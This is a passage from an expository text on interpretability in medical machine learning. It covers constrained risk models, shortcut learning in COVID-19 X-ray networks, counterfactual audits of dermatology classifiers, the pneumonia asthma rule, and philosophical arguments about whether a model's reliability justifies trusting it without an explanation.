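To correct the model, Vallon and colleagues retrained it with monotonicity constraints on the nine features. In a method based on decision trees, such a constraint applies when a tree splits the patients into groups. If a tree splits them by T stage, the algorithm rejects any split that would predict higher survival for the higher-stage group, and it limits later splits so that they can't undo this. Each tree's prediction then falls or stays level as the stage rises, so the sum of the predictions does too. This holds for each individual patient, so the constraint is stronger than the check on the averaged curves.

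The constrained model's curves fell as the clinicians expected, and its AUC was also 0.77. Vallon and colleagues cite earlier work by Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in which medical experts preferred rules that respected such constraints, and respecting them did not make the rules perform worse.

A model can change its behaviour this much without losing accuracy, and Vallon and colleagues favour underspecification as the explanation, a term they take from D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently. The formulas 2a and 2b from the discussion of SHAP values are an extreme case, because if a and b are always equal in the data, both formulas get the same score on any test that uses it. Models with 23 features and hundreds of trees can differ in far more ways while scoring about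 the same. Which one the developer ends up with can depend on chance, such as which patients were in the training sample. Expert knowledge can help the developer choose among them because it adds information that the test score doesn't contain.

Vallon and colleagues examined this by training both versions on samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. With 100 or 200 patients the constrained model was more accurate, presumably because prior knowledge helps most when data are scarce. With larger samples the two versions were equally accurate. The differences between their predictions, rankings of patients and SHAP values shrank as the samples grew, but levelled off well above zero. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the data may also have contributed to the bumps, so underspecification is a plausible explanation, but they haven't isolated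 it from the others.

One test of whether the procedure would accept any constraint was to force the same nine features to *raise* survival. The resulting models did significantly worse than the unconstrained ones at every sample size. The records were therefore sufficient to rule out a badly wrong rule, but not to choose between a smooth decline and a bumpy one.

After eliciting an expectation from experts, a developer can impose it on the model, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, the developer has to find out why before going further. The experts may be mistaken, or the records may reflect something other than the disease, as in a well-known case where a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. If accuracy stays the same, the data are compatible with the expectation but don't confirm it.

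### Could clinicians pick the better model?

Experts need some training to read plots of a whole model, so it would be convenient if they could instead look at explanations of single predictions and choose the model with the better reasoning. Companies improve language models in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Vallon and colleagues tested whether this could work for a risk model.

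Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video about the task and answered ten questions to show they understood it. Each then assessed 36 patients, making 216 in all. For each patient, a slide showed two SHAP bar charts side by side, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, with the five most important features in each. The clinicians didn't know how the models differed and had to choose the better prediction. All the models were trained on samples of 400 patients, a size at which the two versions were about equally accurate but behaved differently.

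The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations were further apart. Vallon and colleagues measured this distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the models' SHAP values. Each extra unit of distance raised the log-odds of choosing the constrained model by 0.29 (p = 0.031). This multiplies the odds by about 1.34, which would raise a 50% probability to about 57%.

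Vallon and colleagues regard this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could help improve such models, but the overall result is much less encouraging. Across all 216 patients, the clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with chance. If they favored it when the charts differed most, they must have favored the other model when the charts were similar. Their average confidence was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, whichever model they chose.

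The experiment was small, and each patient went to only one clinician, so we can't tell how much two clinicians would have agreed. But there is also reason to expect a poor result, because SHAP values don't show how a prediction would change if the PSA were higher, which is where the constrained model differs. Specialists can know clearly what a model should do and still be unable to recognise that it does something else if they are given the wrong kind of explanation.

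### Which part of the image matters?

Images need a different approach. A radiologist can't say whether the risk of pneumonia should rise with the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, but can say which parts of the X-ray bear on the diagnosis. The simplest way to test whether the model relies on those parts is with a saliency map, or heatmap.

One method for making heatmaps, Expected Gradients, starts from a comparison image x′ and blends it gradually into the image x that needs explaining. Along the way it measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. It multiplies this sensitivity by the difference between the two images at that pixel and averages the result over many comparison images:

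φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here α runs from 0 (the comparison image) to 1 (the image itself). For a linear model, the formula multiplies a pixel's weight by the pixel's difference from the average, as the SHAP values did for the lender's simple formula.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied this method to networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several research groups had published such networks with high scores in the first year of the pandemic. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the side markers in Oh and Jin's example, then separated the two classes perfectly.

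DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a data set of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The final figures are in DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). A network trained on this data set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources, but 0.76 on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A network trained on the Spanish images did no better, although their positive and negative cases at least came from the same region. Its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first data set. The researchers tried nine other network designs, and all had the same problem.

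The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look for the disease. Besides the side markers, they frequently highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

A heatmap can be misleading, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the highlighted regions by editing the images and running the network again. When they pasted a side marker from a positive X-ray into a negative one, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, taking the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost one half. Pasting anything into an image might disturb a network, so as a control they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four of these had a larger effect than the marker. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they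 tended to be in the positive images. This raised the log-odds by about 6.5, though the predicted probability remained below 1%. They later repeated both experiments on a random sample of X-rays and found the same pattern.

The developers of several of the earlier networks had also made heatmaps and reported no problems. According to DeGrave's thesis, they had typically shown one to three images. With so few, the heatmaps could easily happen to highlight the lungs in every example. The thesis recommends examining a sample large enough to represent the whole collection, which takes a lot of work and requires knowledge of the field.

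### Removing a shortcut

Removing a shortcut that a check has exposed may not make a model more reliable. DeGrave and colleagues cropped every X-ray to its central part to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better at the new hospitals. The markers clearly had an influence, so the most likely explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts and the retrained network relied on others.

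Better data helped more. The researchers assembled positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. The new collection was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Spanish one, but networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, up from 0.70. Their heatmaps concentrated more on the lungs but still highlighted some of the suspicious regions.

Testing at another hospital is a valuable check, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. In both of the original data sets, a larger share of the men than of the women had COVID-19. Networks could also predict a patient's sex from an X-ray very accurately, with an AUC above 0.94 even on images from new hospitals. A COVID-19 detector could therefore improve its score by guessing the patient's sex, even on the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues show that this shortcut was available, but not how much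 their networks used it.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one suspicious property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the collection contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

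But automated searches can raise false alarms. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods that search for shortcuts in a network's internal representation of an image. They ran nearly all of them on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. Such a detector is therefore worth testing first on data known to contain no shortcuts, for the same reason that DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches.

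### Letting physicians describe the difference

Heatmaps work best when the suspicious feature, such as a marker in the corner, is confined to one part of the image. They are less useful for a feature like colour balance, which affects the whole photograph. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* also argues that heatmaps mainly locate the influential regions, give little insight into which features of those regions matter, and invite confirmation bias.

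DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin spots that resemble it. Two came from publicly available smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. The study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared in its final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

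For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They designed the training so that the generator would change only things that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then compared these pairs, called counterfactual explanations, without knowing which classifier they came from or which picture was the "malignant" one. In thousands of responses, the dermatologists judged which picture looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list compiled from those descriptions.

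The dermatologists didn't write down any expectations in advance, but blinding served a similar purpose, because they couldn't adjust their descriptions to suit what a classifier ought to be doing. The researchers afterwards compared the descriptions with the medical literature and expert opinion.

Many of the findings were reassuring. For every classifier, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, and darker lesions nearly always counted towards melanoma, as they do for dermatologists. The one exception was the classifier ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), a type of image it had not been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion or to irregular networks of pigment, both of which dermatologists use.

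But the classifiers also responded to the texture, hair and pinkness of the skin around the lesion. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it consistently counted towards melanoma. The effect was most prominent in the classifier modelled on the competition winner, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have mixed up skin tone with lighting, so either could have caused the effect. Either would be a concern for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

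DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one of the findings by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recording how the predictions changed. A classifier called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different camera setting could plausibly have a similar effect.

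Most of the other findings have not been confirmed in this way, because nobody can yet add a feature such as an irregular pigment network to a photograph without altering anything else. How often the dermatologists noted a difference is also a poor measure of its influence, since people can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier. The method can also only find patterns that a dermatologist can see and describe.

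### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets the tester choose what to change in an image, whereas the generator determined the changes in the skin study. The tool takes a real chest X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces an X-ray of the same chest with that finding added. It combines an existing generator of chest X-rays with an existing image editor and needs no further training.

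This tool makes it easy to test expectations about which changes to an image should affect a prediction. Many X-ray models estimate the probability of several diseases at once. If the tester adds fluid around the lungs to a normal X-ray, the predicted probability of fluid should rise, while that of a hernia should barely change.

The test depends on the quality of the edited images, so Cooke and colleagues had two radiology readers assess 800 of them. About 93% looked realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers left out those two findings. Realism has to be tested separately for each type of image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) found that experts couldn't distinguish edited photographs of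 the retina from real ones, but could spot edited retinal cross-sections more often than by chance.

Cooke and colleagues tested four published models, and all of them failed because adding any one disease also changed the predictions for the others. To compare models, the researchers converted each prediction to a percentile, its rank among the model's predictions for all patients. In a model called ElixrB, the predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs changed the most, rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ did best, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every finding by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned in part that a chest with one disease probably has others, which is true of many patients but doesn't help a doctor tell which disease is present.

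Part of the effect came from the tool itself. Its edits often enlarged the heart when this wasn't requested, in 35% to 50% of cases for most findings and in 92% for fluid in the lungs, which heart failure commonly causes. A model that then predicted an enlarged heart was correct. A rise in the prediction for hernia is harder to explain this way. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also contain traces that models can detect but radiologists can't see.

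They then used the tool for correction, training a new model on real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with a published model trained on real X-rays from the same hospital. On held-out images from that hospital, the new model had a higher AUC for all six findings, with the largest gain for fluid in the lungs, from 0.766 to 0.901. On images from a Spanish hospital, it did better on five of the six findings and slightly worse on lung masses. Models trained on much larger collections still mostly did better than the new model on the Spanish images.

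The retrained model largely passed the test that the others had failed, but it developed a milder fault in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate other findings when one was present. Only one disease had been added to each edited training image. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same image in future training, or recalibrating the model.

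## What does agreement or disagreement with experts show?

When a model fails a check against expert knowledge, the cause can be outside the model. Some of the errors that Cooke and colleagues seemed to find in X-ray models came from their editing tool. A passed check can also mislead, because a model may agree with experts on almost everything and still be dangerous to use. A well-known study of pneumonia illustrates both problems.

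### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. About one patient in ten died. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models.

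Those models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. The project also trained a less accurate system that produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner.

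Some made-up numbers show why the rule was unsafe. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if doctors sent them home and 5% would die with intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. Nearly all the asthmatics in the records had intensive care, so a model trained on those records predicts a risk of about 5% for asthmatics, lower than the 11% for other patients. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home, and their risk would rise to 20%.

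Testing on held-back records could not have exposed the danger, because those records describe the same kind of treated patients. The unsafe model even scores better on this test than a safer one would. A model that gave asthmatics their untreated risk of 20% would rank them above patients who actually died more often, which would lower its AUC. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes the same point about the real model, whose unsafe predictions give it high accuracy on the test set.

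The researchers felt certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have tried several repairs, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or removing the asthma feature, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

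Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The curves can take almost any shape, but a reader can look at them one at a time, so the model is inherently interpretable. It was also the most accurate model in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests (which average many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

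The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, adds heart disease to the list. It suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, and that nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. So the researchers seem to have been right to worry about unseen patterns.

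An expert can edit this kind of model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term, however, treats asthmatics as average patients, which still understates their risk if they stay at home. Redrawing it requires someone to decide how much higher the risk should be, and the records contain too few asthmatics who went without special care to estimate this well.

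### Where a mismatch comes from

The doctors' belief about asthma conflicted with the pattern in the records, but in a sense both were right. The doctors believed that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous when the care is the same, which is a causal claim, while the pattern in the records was predictive and showed that asthmatics who get their usual care tend to survive.

Other mismatches involve a mistake. The experts may believe something false, the data may misrepresent the patients, the model may have learned something the data don't support, or the explanation may misdescribe the model. The table gives a test for each possibility, starting with the easiest.

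| Source of the mismatch | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | A partial dependence plot has a bump that comes only from impossible patients | Change the feature in realistic cases, run the model, and see whether the predictions move as the explanation implies |
| The model | Predicted risk drops after the age of 100 | Retrain on other samples and with other algorithms, and see whether the pattern persists |
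| The data | The records contain no heart rates between 40 and 120 | Find out how the values got into the records, and look for the pattern in data that someone collected differently |
| The experts' belief | Asthma appears to protect patients | Compare patients who had the same treatment, or run an experiment |

Caruana and colleagues could skip the first test because their curves are the model itself. For the second, they trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied. The drop after 100 had wide error bars and rested on very few patients, so they attributed it to mild overfitting, meaning the model had fitted noise. The asthma pattern, by contrast, appeared in the rule-based system, logistic regression and the new model, and three such different methods are unlikely to make the same accidental mistake.

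Retraining on the same records can't reveal a fault in them. The heart-rate curve looked strange, with a high risk at both extremes and nothing to distinguish patients in between. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The records apparently showed zero for every rate between 40 and 120. Any algorithm trained on them would have had the same gap, and finding it took someone who knew that a living patient can't have a heart rate of zero.

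If the pattern survives these tests, the experts may be wrong, or their belief and the pattern may concern different things. For asthma, the researchers would need to compare asthmatics with other patients who had the same treatment. If the asthmatics then died more often, the doctors would be right about the cause, and the records would still be accurate about the outcome under usual care. That comparison could mislead, however, because doctors give intensive care to the sickest patients. An experiment would settle the matter, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care for the sake of better data. *Goals of Interpretability* attributes the asthma pattern to missing information about later treatment, which would make it a fault of the data. Either explanation calls for information about treatment.

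Whether the mismatch needs correcting depends on how the model will be used. Caruana says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, and the low risk for asthmatics is correct for that purpose.

### When the experts are wrong

In the post *Supervised Machine Learning for Science is published*, Molnar writes that researchers can build domain knowledge into a model and can also judge that knowledge by how well it predicts. Molnar recommends the second use as a way to challenge a field's core beliefs.

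The pneumonia study contains a small example. The 1990s project used logistic regression in a form that could not handle continuous measurements, so medical experts carefully divided each one into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. Age, for example, became ten ranges, the widest covering 18 to 39 and the narrowest 73 to 75. When Caruana and colleagues retrained their own model on these ranges, its AUC on the test patients fell by about 0.01. The curves the model had learned from the raw measurements described the risk better than the experts' ranges did.

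A difference of 0.01 is small, but the model's whole lead over logistic regression was only 0.014. The result shows that using the experts' ranges discarded useful information, but not that the experts were wrong about which patients were in danger. To overturn a belief like that, a model's curve would have to be confirmed in new data, and then preferably in an experiment.

### How much is a pass worth?

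The pneumonia model agreed with doctors on many points, predicting higher risk for patients who were old, had cancer, breathed fast or had a fever above 40.5 °C. This agreement did not make it safe for asthmatics. Nearly any model trained on those records would have passed the same checks, including the ones the researchers thought too risky to use.

The value of a pass depends on how much more often a sound model passes than a faulty one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it like this:

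odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound model passes ÷ chance that a faulty model passes)

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut. A sound model would pass a general check, such as whether risk rises with age, 90% of the time, and a shortcut model would pass 60% of the time. If the model passes, the odds that it is sound rise from 1 to 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5. The developer learns very little, because the probability that the model is sound rises only from 50% to 60%.

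Suppose the developer instead designs the check to detect the suspected shortcut, and a model that relies on it passes only 10% of the time. If the model passes, the odds that it does not rely on the shortcut are then 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, or a probability of 90%.

| Check | Sound model passes | Shortcut model passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
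| Aimed at the shortcut | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that failing even the general check is informative, since it lowers confidence from 50% to 20%. Confidence after a check also depends on confidence before it. Someone who gave the model only a 20% chance of being sound would raise that to 27% if it passed the general check, or to 69% if it passed the aimed one.

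A developer usually can't make up for weak checks by running many of them, because the checks are rarely independent. A model that gets the effect of age right will probably also get the effect of the number of other illnesses right, whatever it has learned about asthma. If six general checks were independent, they would together multiply the odds by 1.5⁶ ≈ 11, slightly more than one aimed check.

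A developer needs to suspect a particular fault to design a check for it. After the discovery about asthma, a natural step would have been to list every condition for which doctors give extra care and see whether any of them lowered the predicted risk. That check would probably have found the same fault with chest pain and chronic lung disease. But passing it would have ruled out only this kind of fault, and a model can have several shortcuts, as the COVID-19 networks probably did.

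Agreement is also weaker evidence when the experts and the model have the same sources. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that when people and a model reach the same conclusion from different features, they are independent sources and the conclusion gains support. If they rely on the same features, their agreement can support the way people use those features, but it is not fully independent evidence for the conclusion. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that even the support for how people use the features disappears if they and the model share a bias, which could easily happen when the model is trained on the experts' own past decisions.

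### Stories that come after the plot

People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think and to accept it too readily, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They give a curve little scrutiny when it has the shape they expected, and they may make up an explanation when it doesn't.

The age curve in the pneumonia model shows how easy it is to find an explanation for a model's patterns. Predicted risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement at around 65, which could change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. They wonder whether the second arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They also suggest that the drop in risk after 100 might be due to a rare group of people whose genes help them survive into old age.

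They offer these explanations as possibilities, add that the jump at 86 may be an artefact, and propose training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. A less careful team could have treated each explanation as a reason to accept the curve.

Suppose reviewers in the previous example explain away half of all failures. A sound model now passes the aimed check 95% of the time instead of 90%, and a shortcut model passes 55% of the time instead of 10%. The odds after a pass are 0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7, so confidence that the model is sound rises to only 63% instead of 90%. If reviewers can explain away every failure, every model passes, so a pass is no evidence that a model is sound.

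Writing expectations down beforehand prevents this, but the list can't cover everything. Nobody would have thought to include "some patients have a heart rate between 40 and 120". Looking at plots without a list is still a good way to discover faults, and an explanation for an odd curve can be true, as it was for asthma, but it needs separate evidence. For instance, if retirement explains the jump at 67, the jump should be smaller among people who kept the same insurance and continued working.

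### The case for relying on tests alone

Several philosophers argue that if a model has proved reliable, people can be justified in believing its outputs without knowing how it produces them.

Alex London made the argument for medicine in 2019, and Buijsman summarises it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments made sense in theory but harmed patients. The best reason to use a treatment is therefore that it worked in randomised trials, even if nobody can explain why. London concludes that hospitals should choose algorithms the same way.

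Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, generalize the idea into what they call computational reliabilism. They note that no human can check every step of a large computer simulation, so if justification required such a check, nobody could be justified in believing the results. They turn to Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good too.

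Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly implements its mathematical model, and validation, which compares its results with the real world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results on which quite different models agree
- a history of successes and failures with the same techniques
- expert knowledge, which they call "a rather weak source" on its own because it can be idiosyncratic

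Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They add that an explanation tool can't solve the problem, because the user would first need a reason to believe the tool. Buijsman replies that this regress is not inevitable, since some tools correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. For example, a counterfactual explanation reports a change to the input that alters the output.

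Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that there may be better ways to achieve them. For example, one can detect discrimination by examining the training data and comparing outcomes between groups. Krishnan also doubts that explaining how a network works would count as a justification. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes the paper in *Against Interpretability* and quotes its comparison to someone who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

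This disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, Krishnan recommends testing classifiers "to see what features they actually track". Many people would call such testing interpretation, and it is what a check against expert knowledge needs. Krishnan's argument counts mainly against requiring someone to follow every step inside the model.

Computational reliabilism also requires more than a good test score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 ID photographs. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's classification, however accurate, does not justify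 anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. For Durán, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on scrutiny by a research community.

Durán can reject this model without looking inside it, because its purpose conflicts with what is known about crime. The pneumonia models had a sensible purpose and sensible features, but they used one feature, asthma, in the wrong way. The readable rule exposed this problem, which general scientific standards would not have singled out.

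### What the tests leave out

London's comparison with drugs sets a high standard, which the pneumonia models hadn't met. They had a high AUC on old records but hadn't been through a clinical trial. A trial would have let their predictions influence who went home, and it would have revealed the problem with asthma through patients' deaths. Reading the rule revealed the problem before anyone was at risk. So even someone who agrees with London that a trial should be the final test has a good reason to interpret a medical model.

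Buijsman also objects to the comparison because doctors decide whether to use a drug, whereas a model helps them decide or decides for them. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why a particular patient should take it.

Tests also provide little evidence about how a system will behave under different conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into flight. Its engineers had reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number larger than any in the earlier successful flights and too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

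Durán uses the Ariane case to answer Paul Humphreys, who argues that a single grave error can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability even if it hardly changes the error rate. In Durán's view, such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have caught the Ariane fault. This is a fair defence of reliabilism as a theory, but it helps less in practice with a trained model. Engineers can compare code with a specification of what it should do, but for a model that has learned from examples, the nearest thing to a specification is often what experts expect of it. Comparing the model with those expectations requires finding out how it behaves.

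Software could also flag unusual cases, which Buijsman thinks would be Krishnan's answer. This helps, but Buijsman notes that the software can't distinguish the unusual cases a model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise argues that opacity in medical models is a problem because it can undermine efforts to make them work beyond the original setting and can impair the decisions clinicians make with them.

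Models with equal test scores can also behave differently. The two prostate cancer models that Vallon and colleagues compared had the same AUC, although one predicted better survival at some later stages of the disease. As a reliabilist could point out, the two models are equally reliable on average for patients like those in the records. But a hospital has to choose one, and it can't use the AUC to decide.

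A high success rate doesn't help someone challenge a result they believe the model got wrong. Suppose a face-matching program is right 99 times in 100, and it places an innocent man at the scene of a crime. The 99% gives the court a reason to believe the program, but it doesn't help the man show that his case is an exception, because the rate would be the same either way. If he learned that the match depended on the shape of a mouth that was half hidden in the photograph, he could challenge it.

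Buijsman observes that people settle disagreements by asking each other for reasons, and doubts that accuracy figures and lists of features can fully replace those reasons. Buijsman doesn't claim to have proved that explanations are necessary, and thinks the need for them depends on the stakes and on how well people can catch mistakes without them. A refused loan applicant who is told only that the lender's model is 95% accurate can accept the decision or complain in general terms, but if she is told that the refusal depended on a debt she has already repaid, she can send in the receipt. The receipt will only help if the model's decision really did depend on that debt.

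## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

The explanation a loan applicant receives won't help her if it is false and the model actually relied on her postcode. When the lender's experts compare a curve or heatmap with what they know about borrowers, they likewise learn about the model only if the curve or heatmap describes it correctly. A false explanation can lead them to reject a sound model, or to approve a faulty one because the explanation omits a shortcut the model uses.

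Suppose explanations fail to reveal half of all shortcuts, and a model with a hidden shortcut passes the check as often as a sound one. The check for a shortcut, which earlier raised confidence in the model from 50% to 90%, would then raise it only to 64%.

### Accurate or convincing

An explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing, without being faithful to how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a text generator that writes a reason for each of a model's decisions. Its developers train it on reasons people have written, so it learns to write reasons that people would find sensible, whether or not they match the model's calculation. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. The saliency map that showed an insect classifier relying on bubbles was accurate, but an entomologist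 might well have assumed the map was broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but false. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the judge sees such an explanation with the prediction, the judge may rely on factors that played no part in it.

They also argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. So when Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians to choose between SHAP charts, their choices could measure only plausibility.

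An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it made its decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a third quality alongside the other two.

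No explanation simpler than the model can be right about it in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than call it simply faithful or unfaithful. Researchers have mostly tried to measure faithfulness by changing the model's weights, training data or input in a way whose effect they can predict, then checking whether the explanation fits that effect.

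### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They used several methods to make saliency maps for image classifiers. Then they replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and made new maps after each step.

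In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess the labels of new images, so a map of what it had learned ought to look different from a map of a network trained on the correct labels.

The simplest method, the gradient, measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Its maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. A viewer could easily accept the outline of a bird as a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

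Integrated Gradients did better than it appeared to. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its maps still showed the bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone who looked only at the shape could have mistaken a map of the randomised network for a real explanation. DeGrave and colleagues used a closely related method, Expected Gradients, on chest X-rays, so they had good reason to confirm their heatmaps by editing the images.

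Later work has weakened the case for using this test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

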